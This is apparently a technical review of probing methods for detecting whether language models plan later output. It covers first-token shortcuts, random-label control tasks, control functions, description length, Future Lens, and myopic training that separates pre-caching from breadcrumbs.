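For the animal stories, the researchers also discarded responses with no animal or more than one. Their filter on the first two words would pass a story that began "A chatty parrot", because the animal is the third word. Most sample stories name the animal later. For a prompt in which a girl goes for a walk, one response begins "As she strolled through the park, she noticed a group of birds". The first token "As" gives little information about the animal, but the walk in the prompt makes a park likely, and a park makes birds likelier than a whale. A probe that detects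 an outdoor setting would beat 25% on this task, and the filter can't remove that advantage because it applies only to the response.

The length task has no constraint. The chat models receive only the request, and the researchers discard only responses that are incomplete, longer than 1,000 tokens or shorter than 8. Responses that open with "Yes" may well be shorter than those that open with "Here", and a request for an essay produces a longer response than a request for a synonym. The probes could use both patterns. For all four chat models, the correlation was higher for length, the task with the least protection against these shortcuts, than for reasoning steps.

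### Responses cut off before the key word

The scores may also include examples in which the model had already written most of its response. To get more data, Dong and colleagues cut responses off at random points several tokens before the key information, such as the animal's name, the selected option or the end of the response. They then ran the model on the prompt plus the truncated response and stored the hidden states at the cut. They put each truncated response in the same part of the 60:20:20 split as its original. This prevents a probe from being trained on one version of a response and tested on another, but it also puts truncated responses in the test sets. They don't report a separate test score for the states at the end of the prompt.

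For multiple-choice answers, this is a serious problem. If the Sammy response stops a few tokens before "B", the text already contains "so he would go to a populated area". Anyone with the list of options can then name the answer the model is about to write. Suppose half of a test set consisted of such cases and the other half of states from before the response, and a probe got the first half right but only guessed on the second. With five options, its accuracy would be 100% on the first half and 20% on the second. Its overall accuracy would be 60%, three times chance, even though it could not predict answers from the prompt.

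The length results could be inflated in a different way. For reasoning steps, the label is the number of steps that remain. The length label may likewise be the number of tokens that remain, since the researchers computed new labels for the truncated responses. A response cut just before its end would then have a label close to zero. If half of the test examples were cut this way, a probe that only detected whether the response had begun would reach a rank correlation of 0.75, because it would rank every complete response above every truncated one. The base models' correlations of 0.41 to 0.64 suggest that the actual data were less extreme, since a probe should be able to detect the start of a response in any model. Some inflation is still possible, but estimating it would require knowing the share of truncated examples.

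Truncated examples can't explain the whole result for the animal task, because Hanna and Ameisen's probes also succeeded on it using only states from the end of the prompt.

The truncated examples also affect the paper's finding about how probe accuracy changes over a response. Dong and colleagues applied their trained probes at evenly spaced positions within responses, stopping just before the animal's name when probing for the animal and continuing to the end when probing for answer correctness. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model starts with an outline of its response, shifts to local, token-by-token generation, and then returns to a clearer plan as the context builds up.

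The rise at the end can be explained without planning. By then the text contains more clues to the animal, and in the correctness task it eventually contains the chosen option. The dip in the middle may come from the training data. If the cuts fell mostly near the key word, the probes were trained on states from the start of responses and close to the end, with few from the middle. Probes often do worse on kinds of states that were missing from their training data, even when those states still contain the information. Training a new probe at each position could test whether the middle states contain it. If the dip disappeared, the information would have been present in the middle in a form that the original probes could not read.

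### Transfer, small probes and layers

Dong and colleagues did not train a predictor on the first token or the words of the prompt, and ran no control task. *Where's the Plan?*, by contrast, compares its probes with word frequencies and gives a confidence interval for every accuracy. Dong and colleagues give other arguments that their probes detect more than accidental correlations.

The probes still work on a second dataset, which excludes some explanations. A probe that had memorised the names in TinyStories or a phrase peculiar to GSM8K should fail on ROCStories or MATH. The large drops in the table suggest that part of the original score came from such features, or that the datasets differ in their range of lengths and difficulties. The rest of the score could still come from a shortcut, because the two datasets in each pair share a task and the researchers used the same kind of prompt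 for both. Long problems with many quantities take more steps in MATH as well as in GSM8K, and a chat model that tends to open short answers with "Yes" will probably do so in AlpacaEval too.

They also found that small probes were enough. Accuracy stopped improving at about 16 units for structure attributes, 32 for content and 8 for behavior, and very large probes sometimes did worse. So the probes are unlikely to be computing the response themselves, as the perfect probe described earlier would by rerunning the model. But a probe with 8 units on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers still has about 33,000 weights, enough to memorise a few thousand labels. A probe's simplicity also isn't evidence against a first-token shortcut. The model itself needs only a weighted sum to get from the final hidden state to the score of each possible next token, so information about the first token is among the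 easiest for a small probe to find.

The third argument is based on how predictable the attributes were at each layer. Structure attributes were hard to predict in early layers, easiest in the middle and somewhat harder again near the end. Content attributes were easiest to predict in late layers. Behavior attributes were about equally predictable at every layer after the first few. The researchers argue that the attributes emerge through successive transformations and are not present in the initial embeddings, which suggests learned computation rather than "simple statistical correlations".

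The low scores in the earliest layers can't support this conclusion. Within each task, the prompts for a given model end with the same template text, so the vector at the last position is the same for every prompt until attention brings in information from earlier positions. Any property of the prompt, even its topic or language, would therefore be absent from that vector at first and appear after some layers. A probe that relied entirely on the prompt's wording would show the same initial rise.

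The later layers are more informative. The next token should be easiest to read at the final layer, so a length probe that used only that token should not score lower there. The decline after the middle layers suggests that the length probes also used other information, although this may be the type of request rather than a planned length. A first-token shortcut would produce the late peak for content attributes, but so would a model that chooses an animal or an option in its last layers. The early plateau for behavior attributes suggests an input shortcut. If correctness is almost as predictable after a few layers as after thirty, the probe may be detecting a difficult topic before the model has worked out its answer.

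The missing comparisons would take little work, since the responses and hidden states already exist. A first-token baseline would show how much of the length score the opening explains, and scoring only the states at the end of the prompt would remove the truncated responses. For reasoning steps, where the opening is nearly fixed, a baseline that takes the problem as input would be more useful. Until someone makes these comparisons, the results show only that the attributes are decodable. The evidence is strongest for the animal task, which has been independently repeated.

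### From prediction to control

Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information they found influences the response, and they suggest intervening on the hidden states in future work. Hanna and Ameisen's patching had little effect on the animal, but length may be different. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng et al. (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They found a direction in the hidden states (a pattern of numbers that can be added or subtracted) that predicts how long the reasoning will be. Adding or subtracting it changes the score of the token that ends the reasoning, which affects the reasoning's length.

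This is evidence of causal use, but the model need not have fixed a length in advance. If a hidden state makes the end token slightly less likely at every position, the reasoning will be longer on average. A probe could then predict the length reasonably well from this general tendency to continue, even though the model has not represented where it will stop.

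## Random-label control tasks: from parts of speech to later output

The probes that Dong and colleagues trained had enough weights to memorise thousands of labels, and without a control task we can't tell how much memorisation helped the probes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure memorisation. Hewitt and Liang studied parts of speech, a property of words already in the text. Their method needs changes before it can detect a first-token shortcut.

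### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. Its lowest layer represents the word alone, and two layers above it add information from the rest of the sentence. They trained the probe on 39,832 English sentences to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or adjective.

For the control task, they drew one tag at random for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Run" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence, whether it was a noun or a verb there. They drew the tags with the same frequencies as in the real data, then trained the same kind of probe on them. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so the probe has to identify the word from its vector and recall the tag it had in training. A probe that has memorised the word-tag pairs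 can only guess on new words, but it will still do well because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives three of their results, in percent, for the first of the two upper layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
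| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe's selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. The large MLP was 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, but it learned the random tags almost as well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, did not make this MLP more selective.

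Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. The linear probe scored slightly higher on the first upper layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower there (26.0 versus 31.4) because it was also more accurate on the random tags (71.2% versus 65.2%). The word itself was evidently easier to read from the first layer. Since a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may come from easier access to the word rather than a better representation of parts of speech.

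### Why random labels miss a first-token shortcut

In experiments on planning, the first token of the response can be a similar clue. It correlates with the target attribute on new prompts too, so a probe can exploit it without memorising arbitrary labels. Random labels destroy this correlation, so a probe that relied on it does badly on the control task, which makes its selectivity high.

In the two-language example, the probe that detected only the language was right 50% of the time. If the researcher shuffles the four labels among all the responses and trains a new probe, it scores about 25% on new prompts. The original probe therefore has a selectivity of 25 points, although it can't tell an affirmative answer from a negative one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That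 conclusion would be wrong here, because the hidden state only needs to encode the language for the probe to reach this selectivity.

Labels assigned at random to each example don't measure memorisation well either. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes probes that sort hidden states into three classes, in models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The probes' accuracy was between 69% and 91% with real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled ones. But if each label is random and the test examples are new, any probe will score about a third, however much it can memorise. The shuffled score is mainly useful for catching mistakes such as using the same examples for training and testing. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by giving each word a fixed random label, so a probe that memorised the labels in training could use them when the same words recurred in the test.

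*Cosine Misleads* (2026) applies the method to multiple-choice questions about images, assigning each question a fixed random letter as the control label. Probes for the answer letter had a selectivity of more than 25 points at the hidden state from which the model produces its answer. This is good evidence that the letter is decodable there, but it is no evidence of planning, since the letter is presumably the next thing the model will write.

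In a control task for later output, it isn't obvious what should get the random labels instead of words. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Whole prompts rarely recur, so a probe gains little by memorising them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, similarly notes that memorised word-label pairs are useless if no test word appears in training. In most planning experiments, however, the test prompts are new but the responses open with words seen in training, so a control task can be built around those opening words.

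### Controls that preserve the suspected confound

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted control tasks to a different recurring feature, the position of a token in the model's written reasoning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B questions from 25 tasks and had each model answer both with written reasoning and directly. They then patched the hidden state from one token of the reasoning into the end of the direct prompt. They labeled the state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not.

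A linear probe had to predict this label from the hidden state alone. The label is the outcome of an intervention rather than a property of later text, but the confound works in much the same way. States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by inferring the state's position.

They tested this with two controls. The origin control assigns each position a random label, shared by all states at that position, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the position. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the states at each position. This preserves each position's success rate, so the control probe can learn which positions tend to succeed but nothing else that carries over to new questions.

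The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), averaged over the 25 tasks. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one, and chance is 0.5.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
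| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The within-position control is the better guide to how much position contributes to the real score. Under the origin control, every state at a position has the same label, so a probe that could read positions perfectly would score 1. Real success rates differ less between positions, so knowing the position helps less. On average, it raised the within-position control probes' scores only 0.03 to 0.05 above chance.

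Results varied by task and model. On multi-step arithmetic, Llama's probe scored 0.879, but its within-position selectivity was 0.180, so the control probe had reached about 0.70 from position alone. Qwen's probe for causal judgement questions scored 0.524, barely better than chance. Within-position selectivity was still positive for all 50 combinations of task and model.

Positive selectivity against labels shuffled within each position rules out position as the whole explanation, but not other confounds. The shuffle also mixes labels between questions. If some questions are easy to recover from almost any state, a probe that recognises easy questions will have positive selectivity even if it can't distinguish the states within one chain of reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested their probes on questions that were not in the training data, but those questions can still resemble the training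 questions in difficulty.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a different kind of shuffle, which moves all the labels of a sequence to another sequence as a block. In its tests, control accuracy stayed close to what position alone would allow, while most of the real probes were almost perfect. This method would suit the data of Dong and colleagues, who took several hidden states from the same response by cutting it off at different points. Ten states from one response provide less evidence than ten from separate responses, so shuffling the labels individually would underestimate how far the score can vary by chance.

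### Constructing the same controls for first tokens

Mehrafarin and Konstas didn't apply their controls to first tokens, but they are easy to adapt. For the origin control, a researcher gives each first token a random label, so every response beginning with "However" has the same label. She then trains a probe to predict the labels from the hidden states at the end of the prompts. The probe can succeed only by decoding the token that the model is about to write.

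The second control, which we can call the within-token control, shuffles labels only among responses with the same first token, as the local permutation test does. The researcher shuffles labels separately within the training, validation and test sets, then trains a new probe on the shuffled labels.

In the "However" and "Indeed" example, the original probe's predictions were right about 69% of the time after the labels were shuffled within each opening word. A probe retrained on the shuffled labels would score 80% by learning to predict the more common verdict after each opening. The table compares this control with a complete shuffle for the invented cases, in percent.

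| Case | Real labels | All labels shuffled | Selectivity | Shuffled within first token | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two languages, probe detects only the language | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| "However" or "Indeed", probe detects only the first token | 80 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 0 |
| "However" or "Indeed", probe with further information | 86 | 50 | 36 | 80 | 6 |

A complete shuffle gives all three probes high selectivity, with little difference between the last two. Under the within-token control, only the probe with information beyond the first token remains selective.

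The original control is less useful here because it shows only that a probe can read the first token, not that the probe relied on that token to predict the real attribute. In the two-language example, if "La" and "The" receive different random labels, a probe that detects the language scores 100% on those labels, and its selectivity is −50 points. Even a probe that predicted all four real answers perfectly would have a selectivity of zero.

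*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity in practice for two grammatical properties, the length and depth of the links between words in a sentence, at every stage of training of two Pythia models. The random labels depended only on the word, which the probe could read easily, while the real labels depended more on context. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so the negative values don't show that the models had learned nothing about these properties.

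Rare openings are a problem for the within-token control, as they are for any comparison within groups. A possible remedy is to shuffle labels among similar tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for word categories, matching tokens on features such as frequency, length and capitalisation. For responses, a researcher might group "However", "But" and "Yet", though the probe could then exploit any differences between them. Each shuffle also takes more compute than one with fixed predictions, because the probe has to be retrained. *Learning to Read Out* uses 20 shuffles per test, so its p-values can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048.

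Even with plenty of data, a positive result could come from the prompt's topic or difficulty, because the shuffle breaks those correlations too. The researcher would have to match responses on these features as well as on the first token.

### Control accuracy depends on the hidden states too

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this by running a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2, once with its trained weights and once with random weights. The accuracy of an MLP probe fell from 69.6% with the trained weights to 45.7% with the random ones. If the result depended only on the probe, the two figures should have been about the same.

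Li and colleagues also tested their own method, which uses a trained prefix instead of a separate classifier. The prefix is a series of vectors placed before the input to steer the model itself towards producing the label. The method's control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%.

The two ways of measuring how much a probe learns on its own then gave conflicting results. On the trained model, selectivity was 19.8 points for the prefix, 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for a linear probe, which makes the prefix look worst. But with the real tags and random model weights, the prefix scored 13.1%, barely more than the 12.6% from always naming the most common tag. The MLP reached 47.9%, so by this second measure the prefix learned the least on its own.

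This seems to happen because the probe must identify each word from the hidden state before it can apply the tag it memorised for that word. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers relies on the same fact. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same hidden states. Between layers or models, a difference in selectivity may only reflect how easily the probe can identify the word.

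For first tokens, this would distort the origin control most. The next token should be easiest to read near the final layer, so control accuracy would rise there and selectivity would fall, even if the forward-encoded information stayed the same. The dependence helps with the within-token control. At an early layer where neither the real probe nor the control probe can read the next token, the control doesn't subtract a shortcut that was unavailable.

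### Control functions and description length

Belinkov reviews two alternatives to control tasks, including the control function of Pimentel and colleagues, who think control tasks penalise the wrong thing. The ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table that repeats each word's tag from training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, although memorising words is part of learning a language.

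Pimentel and colleagues leave the labels alone and simplify the representation. Their control functions discard the context and keep only the word. The gain is the uncertainty about the label that remains after this simplification, minus the uncertainty that remains given the full representation:

$$\mathcal{G} = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $T$ is the label, $R$ the representation and $c$ the control function. For English parts of speech, a probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the label, while a probe on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, left 0.39. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty before probing. Five of eleven languages had a positive gain on this task. BERT's vector also identifies the word, so the true gain can't be negative, and the negative values reflect imperfect probes.

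If $c$ returns the first token of the response, the gain is the information that the hidden state adds to the first token, which is the last term of the chain rule for the two-language example. Unlike the gain over a complete shuffle, this gain excludes whatever the probe gets from a first-token shortcut.

The evidence that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent looks weaker than Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) claim in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, though Belinkov's review accepts their claim. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this good agreement because two versions of the same criterion, one based on accuracy and one on cross-entropy (which also reflects the probe's confidence), correlated about as weakly.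 Their proof also assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. This assumption fails when each word has a fixed random tag, because a representation that identifies the word also determines its tag.

The other alternative measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender has to transmit all the labels in as few bits as possible. In the online version, both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch. The total length is

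$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \text{ in batch } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(a_j \mid h_j)}.$$

Each of the $n_1$ labels in the first batch takes $\log_2 K$ bits to encode, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. In each later batch $b$, up to the last batch $B$, a probe $q_{b-1}$ trained on all the earlier batches predicts each label $a_j$ from the hidden state $h_j$. The more probability the probe assigns to the label, the fewer bits the label takes. The total number of bits is therefore smaller when the probe learns quickly than when it has to memorise many separate cases.

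Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger MLP. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones 173. On the next layer, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. In eight of ten probe settings on the lowest layer, accuracy was misleadingly higher on the random tags, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

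Description length distinguishes memorisation from regular patterns well, but a first-token shortcut is a regular pattern, and usually an easy one to learn. Without a probe, the 1,000 labels in the two-language example take 2,000 bits to encode. A probe can learn to detect the language from only a few examples, which reduces the total to a little over 1,000 bits. To find out whether the hidden state contributes anything more, a researcher would have to compare this total with the description length for a probe that sees only the first token, which in this case is about the same.

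## Tokens a few steps ahead in ordinary text

A later token is the simplest thing to predict about later output. Ordinary text supplies the labels, so researchers don't have to design prompts or define attributes. But the first-token shortcut is a problem here too, because the next token is often a strong clue to the one after it.

### Four tokens from one hidden state

*Future Lens* was an early attempt to measure how much a single hidden state reveals about the next few tokens. The researchers tested four methods on GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Two were linear probes that received only the hidden state. One scored every token in the vocabulary. The other predicted the final-layer hidden state at the later position, which GPT-J's output step then converted into a token.

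The other two methods inserted the hidden state into a separate run of GPT-J and let the model continue from there. In one, that run processed a fixed phrase such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". In the other, ten trained vectors replaced the phrase. The table shows how often, in percent, each method's top choice matched GPT-J's at the method's best layer.

| Method | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
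|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, predicts final hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear probe, predicts vocabulary scores | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Inserted after a fixed phrase | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Inserted after trained vectors | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

The linear probes' accuracy fell quickly with distance, as it did on ordinary text in *Where's the Plan?*. With the fixed phrase, accuracy rose, which would be unexpected if the information came from the hidden state. The equations in *Future Lens* explain the rise. GPT-J receives the first three tokens as input before it predicts the fourth in the separate run, so it can guess the fourth partly from those tokens, whatever the inserted state contains.

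The 46.9% in the last row has the same problem. Measuring how much the hidden state contributed would require repeating the run with the same three tokens and an uninformative state. *Future Lens* does not include this comparison. Its only simple baseline is the bigram model described earlier, which was right 20.1% of the time on the second token. The paper has no baseline for the third and fourth tokens.

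On the second token, the better linear probe beat the bigram model by 9 points. This is weak evidence of information beyond the next token, because a bigram model uses only one token of context. The hidden state reveals the next token almost perfectly at these positions, and it probably also reveals the current one. A probe that combined the two could beat a bigram model without any other information. A trigram model, which predicts each token from the previous two, would have been a fairer baseline.

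The choice of test positions also helped. The researchers kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable passages. At these positions, the trained vectors' accuracy on the second token rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. Names of several tokens, such as "New York", don't seem to account for this, because accuracy on them was slightly lower than average, at 44% for the second token. Other predictable sequences, such as stock phrases, could produce the same pattern.

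With the trained vectors, accuracy on later tokens was highest when the state came from a middle layer, whereas accuracy on the next token was highest at the last layer. The researchers infer that the middle layers encode information about later tokens. However, the method favours the middle layers. When GPT-J processes the later tokens, it can read the inserted state only in the layers above the one where the researchers inserted it. No layers lie above the last one, so a state inserted there can't affect later tokens.

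The trained vectors also use GPT-J's own knowledge. For the text "Marty McFly from", the method recovered "Back to the Future" from the state at "from" in some of the later layers. That state may have contained the whole title, or it may have contained only "Back" and the fact that the topic was a film, in which case GPT-J completed the title during the separate run.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

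Even if a hidden state contains information about later tokens, the model need not have computed it to help predict them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help at later positions, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later as well.

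Pre-caching and breadcrumbs differ in how the model learned to compute a feature. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction errors. A feature is pre-cached if the model learned to compute it from errors on later tokens, and a breadcrumb if errors on the next token were enough for the model to learn it.

Breadcrumbs make a next-token shortcut possible. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model has to represent "New" to predict the next token. A probe can learn from its training examples that "York" tends to follow "New", so it can predict the second token even if the model has computed nothing specifically for that token.

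Breadcrumbs include more than the next token, though. A story's gloomy mood, the example from *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, is also a breadcrumb if the model represents it to choose the next word. A baseline that sees only that word doesn't fully capture the mood. A probe can therefore beat a first-token baseline, and so detect forward-encoded information, even if it uses only breadcrumbs.

Pre-caching can happen without a plan. A model might compute an intermediate result that later positions need, without representing any of the words it will write.

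### Training without signals from later tokens

To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token in a text from the tokens before it. Each prediction has a loss, which is higher when the model gave the correct token less probability. The training program then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would change the total loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

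A prediction at position $j$ depends on the model's computation there and, through attention, on its computation at earlier positions. The gradient therefore has a term for every pair of positions:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ is the weights as used at position $i$. The weights are the same at every position, and the subscript marks where each effect arises. A text with three positions has six terms. In three of them $i = j$, so they improve each position's own prediction. The other three adjust an earlier computation to reduce a later loss, and only these can train the model to pre-cache.

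Myopic training leaves out the terms in which $i$ is smaller than $j$. The model still reads the earlier hidden states through attention, so it predicts from the same information as an ordinary model. But the gradient computation treats those states as constants. A large error at position 3 can therefore change how the model uses the state at position 1, but not how it computes that state.

If a model does just as well after myopic training, it didn't need pre-caching. Wu and colleagues call the difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training the myopia gap. The essay *How LLMs Are and Are Not Myopic* describes the same training restriction and suggests that it might make models easier to interpret.

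### A task that rewards preparation

Wu and colleagues first checked that the method detects pre-caching where it should occur. They invented a task in which each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The correct output is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n .$$

If the switch is 0, the model only has to copy the current number. If it is 1, the model needs the sines of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model can do this easily by computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position in the first layer and adding up ten of the results in the second. The current output doesn't depend on the sine of the current number, so computing it there is pre-caching. Without pre-caching, the model would have to collect ten numbers and compute all ten sines in a single layer, which is much harder.

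Models solved the task with ordinary training but not with myopic training. With $p = 0.3$, the loss was 0.003 for ordinary training and 1.03 for myopic training, compared with 1.26 for a rule that always answers zero. Even with $p = 0.01$, when about 90% of the sines are never needed within the next ten positions, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10.

Probes confirmed how the ordinary models did it. After the first layer, a linear probe could recover $\sin(10x_n)$ but not the sines of earlier numbers. Because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation, the probe couldn't have computed the sine from the raw number, so the model must have computed it. Few probing experiments on language can rule out the probe's own contribution this clearly.

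This task also shows why pre-caching differs from planning an output. The model computes a number that it may need later, but the switches are random, so it can't predict whether it will use that number.

### Results for small and larger models

Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. They compared four versions.

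| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, but reads an ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12. Access to earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93. So the myopic model got about 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from context, even though training had never adjusted its states to help later predictions. This is strong evidence that breadcrumbs are enough for most of what a small model does with ordinary text. It also shows that later positions use breadcrumbs, so evidence that later positions causally use a feature would not show that it was pre-cached.

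The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there was little earlier text to draw on, but fell behind as the text grew longer. One would expect this if ordinary training gives up a little accuracy on the current token to help with later ones.

The third version measures that sacrifice directly. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens did little harm to the ordinary model's current predictions. The ordinary model may still prepare a lot, since a model with spare capacity could compute features for later tokens without making its current prediction worse. The myopia gap is more informative than this figure, but it shows only that a model can do nearly as well without pre-caching, and an ordinary model may still do some.

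For larger models, Wu and colleagues used the Pythia family, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The myopia gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. They conclude that pre-caching becomes "non-negligible" in larger models and write that these models are planning for the future in a way that small ones can't.

The second claim goes further than the evidence, as the sine task shows. The scaling result is also less direct than the GPT-2 result. Training the larger models from scratch would have taken far more text, so Wu and colleagues continued training finished Pythia models on 10 million passages, with either the ordinary or the myopic method. The myopic versions therefore started with weights from ordinary training. Some pre-cached features may have survived, which would make the gap too small. The myopic versions may also have had too little time to adapt,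 which would make the gap too large. Either effect could distort the trend if it varies with model size.

The gap also depends on the task. Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers, padding both numbers with zeros to a fixed length. When they increased that length from five digits to ten, the myopic model's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. The ordinary model reached 99% with the longer padding. Padding zeros are trivial to predict, so an ordinary model can use those positions to prepare the answer, but myopic training does not reward doing so.

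### Tracing a feature to its source

The myopia gap describes a whole model, but to interpret a probing result, it would be more useful to know why the model learned the particular feature being probed. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) introduces a way to find out. For a hidden state at a given position and layer, the method divides the gradient into three parts. The direct part comes from that state's effect on the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from its effect on later tokens. The shared part does not pass through the state. It exists because the model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns for one position also runs at the others.

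The shared part adds an explanation that Wu and colleagues did not consider. A feature may be decodable at a position where it serves no purpose, only because the model uses it at other positions.

To score a feature, Rofin and colleagues first train a model and fit a linear probe, which gives them a direction $w$ in the hidden states. They then repeat the training from the same starting point with the data in the same order. At each step they compare the feature's current value with its value in the finished model:

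$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle w, r_{\theta}\rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*}\rangle\big)^2 .$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the hidden state in the model during training, $r_{\theta^*}$ is the same state in the finished model, and the angle brackets denote the weighted sum that the probe computes. The researchers calculate how much each part of the gradient reduces $R$ at each training step, then add up these contributions over the whole run.

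They applied the method to a small model trained on random games of Othello. The hidden states of this model are known to encode the board. For squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, but the pre-cached and shared contributions were positive, and the shared contribution was larger. The model had thus learned features that were useless for its next prediction.

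In a small model trained on children's stories, parts of speech and grammatical relations came mainly from the direct part. The exception was a token's position in the story, for which the pre-cached part was larger in the middle layers. Myopic training raised this model's loss from 2.53 to 3.29. That gap of 0.76 is six times GPT-2's, although the model had 4 layers and GPT-2 has 12. The two experiments used different texts and amounts of training, so the gaps are not directly comparable, but they clearly depend on more than model size.

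### A look-ahead map for Gemma 2

Retraining a large model would be too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute method for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They took about 16,000 features that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, had found at layer 15. Each feature is a component of the model's hidden states.

They removed each feature at a position $i$ where it was highly active and measured how far the model's predictions changed at that position and over the following tokens. The score is

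$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}},$$

where $d_j$ is the change in the predicted probabilities for token $j$. A feature that mainly affects the next token has a low score, and one that mainly affects later tokens has a high score. The scores ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700, and features at both extremes often concerned computer code. Under several approximations, $Q$ estimates the ratio of the pre-cached contribution to the direct one, but only for the finished model. It can't show which part of the gradient created the feature in the first place.

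Wu and colleagues had proposed that pre-caching might explain why probes can predict later tokens. If that is right, such probes should rely mostly on features with high scores. To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps, much like the probes in *Future Lens*, to predict tokens up to five positions ahead from a hidden state of Gemma 2. They identified the directions in the hidden state that each map relied on most and measured how closely each feature aligned with those directions.

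This alignment correlated negatively with $Q$ for every map. The features the maps used most mainly affected the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis" and conclude that pre-caching and look-ahead are separate phenomena.

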